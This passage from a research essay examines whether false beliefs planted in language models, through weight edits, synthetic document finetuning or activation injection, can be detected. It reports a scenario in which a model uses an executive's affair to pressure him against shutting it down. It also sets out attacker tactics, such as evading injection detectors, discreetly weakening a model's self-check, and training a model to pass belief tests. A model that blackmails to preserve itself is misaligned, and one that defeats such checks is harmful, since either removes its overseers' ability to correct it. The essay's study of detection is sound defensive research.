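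After training on 600 edited matrices, the method could recover the planted word from a new one. For edits made with ROME, it was right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 87% of the time on kinds of fact absent from its training. Someone using the method would learn that "Rome" had been planted, but not that the edit concerned the Eiffel Tower. A separate classifier was trained to identify the relation, such as location or occupation. With Llama 3 8B, its accuracy was 92% when there were two relations to choose from, but only 27% when there were thirty.

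This removes the need for suspect facts, but the checker still needs hundreds of example edits. Youssef and colleagues made theirs in a clean copy of the model. Someone with only the suspect copy would have to add new edits on top of the attacker's, which might be harder to learn from.

Their method for reversing edits needs no examples. It relies on the fact that any matrix M can be written as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

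M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ give the size of each component, and the vectors u and v give its directions. A ROME edit adds one component of this form to the matrix. Because the edit has to outweigh the old answer, its component is usually large, which puts it near the start of the sum. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama, the edit was spread over several of the top components.

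Youssef and colleagues deleted the top components and checked whether the model's next word matched what it had produced before editing. Deleting 15 restored the original output for 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3 8B and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. The deletions removed the planted answer more often than they restored the original one. In GPT-J, for example, the planted answer remained in 2% of cases, but the original returned in 79%.

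The same procedure can show whether a matrix has been edited at all. The test used 100 passages of ordinary text and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each as between 0 and 15 top components were deleted from the matrix. In GPT-J, an edited matrix gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for an unedited one. The gap was smaller in Llama, at 1.84 against 1.36. This check needs only the weights and some unrelated text, though a difference in averages doesn't guarantee that it can reliably classify a single matrix.

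The results for other editing methods show how much depends on the attacker's choice:

| Edit | Planted word recovered | Original output restored, at best |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99% | over 70% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 55% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 3% | 64% |

AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged, nearly defeats EditScope. The planted word is much less prominent in the weights after its edits. Deleting components still works fairly well, but it takes hundreds of deletions in GPT-2 XL and more than two thousand in Llama, and a checker wouldn't know the number in advance.

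### How far does this reach?

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly 7,000 test items to measure the harm from malicious edits, including those that introduce false facts, biased statements or unsafe answers. These edits barely changed scores on general tests of ability, but more specific questions revealed damage. After edits that planted misinformation with ROME, Llama 3 8B's score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2% to 61.1%. But when the researchers asked about particular facts that the edits should not have affected, only 42% of the answers stayed the same.

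In a preliminary analysis, they also trained a classifier like the one from 2024 on GPT-2 XL. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits accurately, but it had to be trained on each editing method and generalized poorly to others. A checker could train a separate classifier for every known method and run them all, but each would add false alarms, and they might all miss edits made with a new method.

Mao and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights are hard to reverse without the original model. The results from deleting components suggest otherwise, at least for the methods Youssef and colleagues tested. Mao and colleagues' reversal experiments used false facts supplied in a prompt, so their evidence on edited weights is weaker.

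Suppression also occurs outside locate-and-edit methods. Xie and colleagues tested models finetuned on the new fact, and the Wikipedia summary brought back the old answer in 49% of their selected cases. They found a similar pattern in unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget something. Some attention heads still carried the supposedly forgotten information, and removing the parts of those heads most responsible reduced the information's average probability from 54% to 29%.

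None of these five studies tested synthetic document finetuning, which is a harder case. Training on tens of thousands of varied documents can change weights in many layers, so there is no particular reason to expect every planted belief to depend on one oversized component or one small set of weights. Some old beliefs seem to survive this training, since the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse-cube law could still recognise the law as false when asked to criticise it. Their adversarial probe gave similar hints for most planted falsehoods but few of the plausible events.

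Some planted beliefs, such as Tom's false memory of last Tuesday's lunch, may not have replaced an older belief. The planted memory might leave a trace in the weights, but removing the memory would leave no belief about that lunch.

If the model had an old belief, current editing methods may leave it in place because they use little compute and aim only to change the answer. After each edit, an attacker could use the checker's own tools to see whether the old answer came back, and keep changing the weights until it didn't. For Tom, that would mean finding and deleting his memories of being an only child as well as planting the belief that he has a brother.

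## Can a mind sense the alteration by looking inward?

An outsider has to question a mind or read its weights to recover an old belief. The mind itself might also be able to sense that something in its processing is unusual. Tom could then become suspicious of the thought that he has a brother, even if it contradicted nothing he remembered. To test whether language models can do anything like this, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices.

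### Injecting a thought

The best-known tests are in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and wrote its answer, he added a steering vector to its activations at one layer. A steering vector is a list of numbers that steers a model towards a concept when added to its activations. To make one for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words.

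A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named the right one. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect anything.

A model can also discover tampering by reading its own words, so it matters when the model reports the injected thought. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so Lindsey argues that it must have used information in its activations. The injected vectors didn't make the model say yes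 more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain its reports.

Lindsey had warned the model that he might inject a thought, but tampering usually comes without warning. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model seemed aware of the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for falsified conversation histories. Even models that can recognise the falsification when asked about it mention it less than 1% of the time when they are just continuing the conversation.

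*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a model's answer while the model was writing it. In all 19 models, the probabilities showed that the text had become more surprising after the change, but almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned the odd word blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. People in choice blindness experiments explain swapped photographs in much the same way.

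### Something is odd, but what?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect something unusual without reliably identifying it.

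Some of these reports may reflect even less. At a layer where the effect looked genuine, the injected model also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often, so a tendency to say yes can't explain all of its answers.

Sensing that something is odd also doesn't reveal the cause. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations alone but said in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported these as injections too. Asked to choose among a strange prompt, an injection and no interference, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues think such models may be detecting irregularity in general. If Tom had the same ability, honest but surprising news about his family might feel just as suspicious as a planted memory.

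### A signal that fades before the answer

A model may carry information about an injection without revealing it in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The model still had stored results from the earlier text, but the vector was no longer altering its activations. They had also fixed the earlier text in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injection from anything it had written.

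In one experiment, researchers measured the average probability that the model would answer "yes". With a plain description of the experiment, this was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could use information from its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

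They also decoded each of the model's 64 layers as if it were the last. Evidence of the injection appeared around layer 48 and was strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100%. That probability then fell sharply over the last two or three layers. This could be because training had taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, but they didn't test that explanation.

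Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found information in the inner layers about which of nine concepts they had injected. The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits, compared with the log₂ 9, or about 3.17, that perfect identification would provide. The model almost always identified programming but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a readout may show only that the injection still has an effect, not that the model recognises it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

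The same prompt document raised the Qwen model's accuracy but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Someone using such a prompt to look for tampering would first need to know how it affects the model being examined.

### How the detector works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, features called gates push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

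Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the assistant training also seems to discourage reports of injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%.

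They had more success with a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's output on every input. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report injections and deny them when there were none. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

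### What training can add

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from detecting 7.9% to 95.5% of injected concepts that were absent from its training. It named 71.2% correctly and raised no false alarms.

They explain what such a detector has to do with a simple statistical model. If h is the model's activation, μ is the activation one would expect for that prompt, and v is the injected vector, the best detector computes

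s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

and reports an injection when s is high enough. Here Σ describes how activations normally vary. An injection stands out if it is strong, or if it points in a direction in which activations seldom vary. Detection in Gemma 2 9B rose steeply with strength, from almost nothing to over 90%.

The formula also requires the detector to have information about v's direction. Gemma detected most vectors computed by other methods if they pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors. It detected only 1% to 9% of the vectors from three methods that gave quite different directions, even at the same strength. An attacker could therefore evade a trained detector by choosing a direction unlike those in its training.

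Detecting interference did not help the models resist it either. Rivera and Africa also injected vectors designed to make models give particular wrong answers to factual questions. In all five models they tested, training to detect injections made these attacks more successful. For Gemma, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The attacks succeeded more often partly because the trained models kept writing fluently under strong injections that made the original models produce nonsense.

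A model that accurately reports an injection may still be unable to inspect its own processing in general. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, the model could only guess, but a probe could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time. The fully trained base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Even on a network with random weights, a probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time, which is better than chance. The location of a strong disturbance is therefore easy to read from the activations, and there is no reason to expect the same of a false belief.

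### Passing disturbances and lasting changes

All these experiments briefly add something to the activations, whereas a planted belief is a lasting change to the weights. The two can have identical effects at first. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains that adding a steering vector does the same thing as changing a layer's bias, the fixed numbers that the layer adds to its output. An attacker could make an injection permanent by storing it in the bias.

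But a planted belief is less likely to seem out of place. In Lindsey's experiment, nothing in the prompt called for the concept of dust. If an attacker edits a model to believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "Rome" becomes active when someone asks where the tower is, just as it would if the belief were genuine.

The edit may also change the model's baseline for what is normal. Rivera and Africa's formula detects an edit by the difference between h and the baseline μ. If μ comes from the same altered weights as h, both may move together and leave no difference to detect. An edit made with ROME might still stand out because its signal is oversized, but synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can adjust many layers together, so the false fact may fit the baseline by the end of training.

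No one seems to have published an experiment in which they edited a fact in a model's weights and then asked the model whether it could sense the edit without outside help. Slocum and colleagues warned their SDF models about recent training on false information, but they were testing whether the models would give up the belief. Rivera and Africa list awareness of weight updates among the abilities a model might have, but cite no evidence for it.

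Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can sense an edit to its weights. They injected a concept but, in one prompt, falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights towards that concept. The model detected the injection about as well as when they described it correctly, so it apparently couldn't tell which kind of change they had made. But they hadn't edited the weights, so the result doesn't show whether a model can sense such an edit.

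A model might instead detect the editing while it is happening. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found that eight models could identify the sentence whose activations had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. Dropout randomly switches off activations, and developers sometimes use it during training. The paper suggests that a model could learn to recognise from this that it is in training. The signal would be absent if the attacker trained without dropout, and it would disappear once training ended.

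Models can sometimes describe lasting changes in their own behaviour. Some models trained to take risks describe themselves as risk-seeking, although *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such self-reports unreliable without special training. But detecting a trait is different from detecting that someone put it there. An edited model that reports believing the Eiffel Tower is in Rome describes itself correctly, and its report gives no sign of the edit.

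In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a finetuned model describe how finetuning changed it. The model's descriptions can include newly acquired knowledge, so a similar adapter might reveal a planted fact. But someone else has to train and attach the adapter, so the model is no longer relying on introspection alone.

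### Altering the faculty that checks

Even if a model could sense planted beliefs, an attacker with write access could alter that ability as well as the belief. Macar and colleagues greatly reduced detection by acting on the gates. Their bias vector was also an alteration, and the model didn't report it. On trials with no other injection, the model answered that it detected no injected thought, as they had trained it to.

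An attacker could also falsify the evidence that the faculty relies on. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to say, which Lindsey had also changed. A surgeon might similarly give Tom both a memory of his brother and the feeling that he had always had it.

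A second faculty could monitor the first, and a third could monitor the second, but this creates a regress, because each new checker needs another to check it and a finite mind eventually runs out of checkers. If they are all stored in the same mind, an attacker who can write anywhere in it can alter every one, and may not have to do so one by one. In Gemma, a single change to the shared gates could hide many different injections.

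The mind could test its detector by having someone inject a harmless concept at random times. If it used to notice 40% of these injections and now notices 10%, something has probably damaged the detector. An attacker could evade this test by disabling the detector only for the planted belief. The mind also has to remember its earlier score correctly, and the attacker could change that memory.

### Does a second alteration make the first easier to find?

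Altering the checker as well as the belief changes more of the mind, so it could leave more signs. Some evidence supports this. When Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections, its score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a broad test of knowledge and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics problems. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that planting hidden behaviours in models changed their average scores on general tests by no more than about 2.5% compared with harmless finetuning, but could change their scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10%.

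But disabling a detector may be much easier than training a new one. Macar and colleagues reduced detection by changing about 200 features, though only while the model was running, so we don't know what damage a permanent version would do. The loss of ability also varies between models, and Rivera and Africa's Qwen models lost much less than Gemma did.

Some illustrative arithmetic shows when the second alteration is worth the risk. Suppose a working checker would catch a planted belief 39.5% of the time and a weakened one 10.1%, borrowing the rates for injections in Gemma. Let x be the chance that someone discovers the weakening when the checker has missed the belief. The attacker's total risk of being caught is then

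0.101 + 0.899x

This is lower than 39.5% as long as x is below about 33%. An attacker should weaken the checker if they can do so discreetly, but not if the changes would badly damage the mind's other abilities.

How easily an alteration can be noticed depends largely on who is looking. An outsider with old test scores can notice a decline more easily than the mind itself can, which is one reason to keep some checks outside the mind. Suppose a surgeon makes Tom believe he has a brother he has never met, and also removes his sense that anything is odd. Tom will feel fine, but his friends may wonder why he is so incurious about this brother.

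## What does it cost an attacker to repair every ripple?

An attacker can try to remove every inconsistency a mind could notice, instead of weakening the faculty that checks its beliefs. For Tom, that means changing every belief that clashes with having a brother in Cleveland, then every belief that clashes with those changes, and so on.

Suppose ten other beliefs depend on each belief. The brother then calls for ten repairs, those call for 100 more, and those for another 1,000. Following the ripple for three steps takes

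10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110

repairs. The last thousand have dependents too, so a fourth step would bring the total to 11,110.

The true number is probably smaller, because many paths lead to the same beliefs and changes fade as they spread. Tom's view of his parents' marriage may depend on both the will and the adoption, but the attacker has to change it only once. Believing he has a brother should greatly change what Tom thinks about his mother, but barely affect what he thinks about the hospital where she gave birth.

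Now suppose the attacker makes 99% of the 1,110 repairs, which leaves 11 beliefs that still clash, and that beliefs nobody has touched never clash. If a checker asks about k of the 1,110 beliefs at random, the chance of finding at least one clash is roughly

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance is 18% with 20 questions and 63% with 100. The table shows how it changes with the share of repairs made and when the checker doesn't know where to ask.

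| Repairs made | Beliefs still clashing | 20 questions near the planted belief | 100 questions near it | 100 questions across a million beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | 88% | over 99.9% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 11 | 18% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.01% |

A checker asking random questions across the whole mind would need about 90,000 of them to match the 63% chance that 100 well-placed questions give.

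Repairs can also cause new clashes. If each one breaks r other beliefs on average, and the attacker has to repair those too, the total becomes

1,110 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,110 / (1 − r)

The attacker needs 2,220 repairs if r, the average number of new errors per repair, is 0.5, and 11,100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the repairs never end. With the editing methods that Huang and colleagues tested, facts near an edit changed wrongly 64.7% of the time. At that rate, r would be about 1.3 even if only two facts lay near each repair. An attacker who used these methods to make repairs one at a time might break beliefs faster than they could fix them.

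### An old problem in AI

AI researchers faced a similar difficulty long before language models, when they wrote programs that used logic to reason about actions. If a robot pushes a tea trolley into the kitchen, the cups on it move too, so the robot has to update its beliefs about the cups. Thielscher's *Ramification and Causality* (1997) defines the ramification problem as handling such indirect effects. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) traces the problem to work by Finger in 1987 and calls listing all of an action's effects "a huge task".

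The program must also work out what stays the same, such as the colour of the kitchen walls, without a separate rule for each fact. This is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) explains that indirect effects are exceptions to the assumption that things stay as they were, so the two problems interfere with each other. An attacker has to solve both, changing the beliefs that depend on the planted one and leaving the others alone.

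Programmers can avoid listing every effect by writing general laws, such as "whatever is on a trolley moves with it", from which the program infers the effects. But Thielscher points out that such laws can also lead to the wrong changes. For example, a law might require a landmark to be in the same city as the river beside it. If someone moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a program could satisfy this law either by dropping the belief that the tower stands by the Seine or by moving the Seine to Rome.

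According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, there are now several solutions to the technical version of that problem. But these solutions require someone to write down the laws, and nobody has done that for the laws that connect all of Tom's beliefs. An attacker could ask a language model to work out the consequences instead, though it would probably miss some. In *ProRAC* (2025), language models tracking objects through a series of actions sometimes updated only some of the objects an action affected, and sometimes changed unrelated objects.

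### The smallest set of changes

An attacker could save work by choosing repairs that disturb as little as possible. Logicians have studied how a reasonable person would do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the leading theory, the AGM model. Its name comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. If K is the set of everything someone believes and p is a new belief, the revised set is

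K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The person first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that p is false, then adds p and whatever follows from it. They should give up as few beliefs as possible, starting with those that explain least.

Deleting Tom's belief "I am an only child" would not be enough, because he could infer it again from his other beliefs. Suppose he has ten separate reasons for thinking it, each made up of two beliefs that together imply it. The attacker has to delete one belief from each pair, and there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to do so, each deleting ten beliefs. Some will be much less noticeable than others. For example, forgetting what his father's will said would affect Tom less than forgetting what the word "only" means.

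The AGM model makes revision look easier than it is because it assumes that people already believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The encyclopedia calls this an unrealistic idealization. The philosopher Isaac Levi took the model to describe what people are committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. The formula therefore describes the result of a perfect set of repairs but gives the attacker no practical way to reach it.

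### Who has the harder search?

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, objected that Quine's web describes an ideal mind that notices every connection between its beliefs. Real people can't check a new belief against every combination of their old ones, so they search only part of their long-term memory, which he compared to a set of files.

People can therefore miss connections between beliefs in different files. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould leaves clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they didn't consider that the mould might be releasing something that stopped the bacteria. Cherniak suggests they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under theory.

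If Tom's memory works like this, an attacker who only has to fool Tom can leave many beliefs unrepaired, because Tom may never think of them together with his brother. An outside checker can bring them together by asking about them. Cherniak cites experiments by the psychologist W. J. McGuire in which people's beliefs became more consistent after they simply stated several related ones. But Tom could become more consistent by giving up either his belief in the brother or the memories that conflict with it.

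Checking consistency is hard for computers too. Computer scientists call a problem NP if its solutions are quick to verify, however hard they are to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the unproven conjecture that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. If it is true, no method can quickly check the consistency of every large set of beliefs.

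This difficulty may affect an attacker less than a checker. A story in which all of someone's beliefs are true proves that those beliefs are consistent, and anyone can verify the proof by checking each belief against the story. An attacker who starts from a detailed life story for Tom that includes the brother already has part of such a proof. But the story must also fit every old belief the attacker keeps, and a few paragraphs can cover only a small part of a life.

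The attacker also has less to search, because only the attacker knows which belief is false. The 1,110 beliefs that depend on it form about 616,000 pairs, while a mind with a million beliefs contains about 500 billion. But once a tip-off directs the checker to the right area, the attacker has the harder task, because the attacker must get nearly every repair right, while the checker needs to find only one contradiction and can easily confirm it.

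One contradiction is enough to expose a planted belief only if untouched beliefs never contradict each other. When they do, as the screening calculation showed, the attacker only has to make the planted belief look ordinary. If untouched beliefs fail 10% of a checker's questions, making 999 of the 1,110 repairs would be enough.

Asking the model more questions would not always reveal an edit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test of a model's behaviour can detect certain alterations to it.

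### When the model makes the repairs

So far, the attacker has made every repair separately. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) doesn't require this, because a model that learns the false fact from varied documents also begins to use it in answers to related questions. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which is roughly 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words. A language model writes these documents, and the attacker only has to supply the few paragraphs of the universe context. The amount of text doesn't have to grow with the number of dependent beliefs, so repairing a ripple of 11,110 beliefs might take no more text than repairing one of 1,110.

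A model can also work out the repairs itself before training on them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, wanted to make models more accurate and easier to update. Their method starts with a statement, such as "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and asks the model what it implies and what it contradicts. The model might infer that the UK is famous for country music, or that country music and the steam train come from the same country. It then labels each statement true or false by choosing the set of labels T that maximises

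c(T) × p(T)

Here c(T) is 1 if the labels respect all the implications and contradictions, and 0 otherwise. p(T) is the probability the model gives to those labels. Finally, the researchers train the model on the statements it has labelled true. To insert a new fact, they fix its label as true, so the model discards whatever contradicts it.

The test used Llama 2 7B and the chained questions from MQuAKE. In one version, the model recalled facts related to the new one, then combined them with it. This produced about 50% more new information than asking for implications directly. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

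| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the new facts alone | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Training on combinations with related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Training on these combinations and direct implications | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The scores for ten edits are imprecise because each run had only 30 questions, but generating the consequences clearly helped. It also weakened the reversal curse. When trained this way on statements naming celebrities' parents, the model could name the child of a given parent 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary training.

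Most of the chained answers were still wrong, even in the best case. Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications, which corresponds to the first ten repairs in the count above, not the next 1,100. Llama 2 is also old and fairly small, and a stronger model would probably work out more consequences. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the method to make false facts logically consistent.

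The method could also help a checker. When Akyürek and colleagues applied it to statements that the model had generated itself, the rate at which the model accepted both of two contradictory claims fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Reducing natural inconsistency in this way should make an edit easier to notice if the developer does it before the attack, but doing it afterwards could make the edit harder to notice. If the model is already confident of a planted belief, the most probable consistent set of labels may mark that belief as true and the facts that conflict with it as false, so the developer could unintentionally complete the attacker's repairs.

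### One training run for many facts

Ordinary SDF needs new documents and another training run each time the attacker wants to plant something else. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with their hybrid, which treats any fact in a special prompt tag as its own knowledge. They used 10,000 documents to plant each of their comparison facts by ordinary SDF. A hybrid trained on the same number of documents, 100 for each of 100 facts, used new facts from its tag without citing the prompt in 65% of answers to simple questions. Training on 10,000 facts raised this to 86%, a gain of about ten points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts.

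After that one run, adding another false fact takes only one sentence in the prompt, although anyone who can read the prompt can see it. The hybrid also did nearly as well as ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, except for events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its training included nothing about such events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but used them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

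The hybrid's beliefs were also easier to remove than those planted by ordinary SDF. In a test with 80 false facts, Sutradhar and Roger told the hybrid twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The hybrid kept the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model.

When challenged, these models often invented repairs. In one example, the tag gave a version of OLMo-2-7B the false claim that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user pointed out that, according to Apple's website, the company began in Cupertino in 1976. The model attributed the confusion to a 2006 campaign to rebrand the Cupertino headquarters, which nobody had mentioned, much as the participant in the shopping mall study supplied a navy skirt. But the same answer included the claim that a designer had drawn the Apple logo in 1977, eighteen years before the supposed founding.

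Repairs that take the attacker no effort may therefore be poor, and each invented detail is one more thing for a checker to question. Sutradhar and Roger ran into this problem when trying to train a hybrid on the answers of models that had each learned one fact by SDF. Most of those models could not support a consistent universe context. The paper mentions this only briefly and gives no figures, but it suggests that a model can firmly hold a planted belief without a coherent picture of the world around that belief.

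### Training to pass the test

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the hybrid further by rewarding it for using a tagged fact without mentioning the tag in its answer or its reasoning. This raised the share of conversations in which it kept the false fact from 47% to 55%. However, they warn that this training directly targeted their main measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to mention the tag, without believing the facts any more than before.

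Some of their failed attempts show how this can happen. At a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 100%. With an earlier version of the reward, which gave credit for referring to the prompt indirectly, belief rose to 95%, but most answers that used the fact also cited the prompt.

The researchers therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in the middle layers into the words it makes more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. As the original model finished reading the tag, this count averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. For the hybrid before the extra training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so it seemed to treat the two alike.

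This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the hybrid believes the tagged facts. Training also lowered the count for false statements that appeared in the prompt without a tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the hybrid may have become less inclined to mark anything in its prompt as false.

An attacker who trained a model to pass a particular test could no longer use that test to tell whether the belief had taken hold, or whether the model would pass a test the attacker had never seen. This gives a checker some advantage, but only if the checker keeps some questions secret.

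### Costs that training doesn't remove

Some claims remain hard to plant however much text the attacker generates. Sutradhar and Roger found that most of the egregious facts were hard to implant with their method, and that such facts were also the least secure after ordinary SDF.

Training can also change parts of the model unrelated to the planted fact. The hybrid's scores on three general tests of ability stayed about the same, but Sutradhar and Roger cite earlier work in which SDF damaged models more widely. Some models trained this way no longer stop at the end of an answer but continue into unrelated text.

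Their own results include a large change in behaviour. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a scenario in which it works as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of his affair in the inbox. The original model used the affair to pressure him in 121 of 240 trials. After both stages of training, and with no false fact in the tag, it did so in 33 of 240. This change may be welcome, but anyone with a record of the model's earlier behaviour could tell from it that something had happened to the model.

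Training on confident descriptions of things that don't exist can also blur a model's sense of what is real. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated

separation = average p(real) for real things − average p(real) for fictional things

where p(real) is the probability of answering "real" rather than "fictional". A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model can't tell the difference. They used 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, and matched each with a real thing of the same kind.

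| Model | p(real) for real things | p(real) for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Hybrid | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models trained by SDF still recognised real things, but had become much more likely to accept invented ones. They were better at rejecting famous fictions such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925, probably because they had already learned that these were fictional.

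This side effect could be very useful to a checker. Each of the 25 models had learned only one false fact, yet the damage appeared in their answers to questions about minerals, rivers and treaties that don't exist. A checker could ask such questions without knowing which belief to suspect. Searching a whole mind for a contradiction might take tens of thousands of questions. But a low score would not prove tampering, because honest training on documents about new products or discoveries might have a similar effect. The result also comes from a single small model, and the hybrid's higher score shows that the damage depends on the training method.

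Editing a mind doesn't change outside records or what other people know. Suppose an attacker has made Tom believe he has a sibling, but ten relatives know he is an only child, and each has a 5% chance per year of saying something that reveals it. If these chances are independent, Tom has a 40% chance of hearing such a remark within a year and a 92% chance within five years. If the attacker has instead planted a memory of what a colleague told Tom over lunch, perhaps only the colleague could contradict it. With the same 5% chance per year, Tom would have a 23% chance of hearing a contradiction within five years.

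## Do altered values give themselves away as altered facts do?

An attacker may care more about what a mind wants than about what it believes. To turn an employee against her employer, for example, an attacker could plant a false belief about the employer or change her loyalty directly.

Ruth, a hypothetical emulation of a bookkeeper, works for a housing charity. The charity found her family a flat when she was nine, and she has twice turned down a better-paid job at a property company out of loyalty to the charity. The company now wants the charity's building. An attacker makes Ruth want the company to succeed, without changing her memories or giving her any false beliefs. She still remembers the flat and the job offers, but she starts sending the charity's accounts to the company.

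### Why the facts don't settle it

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how one could follow from the other. If no set of facts implies what Ruth ought to want, none can contradict what she does want. A map can show that the Eiffel Tower isn't in Rome, but no comparable record shows whom a bookkeeper should be loyal to.

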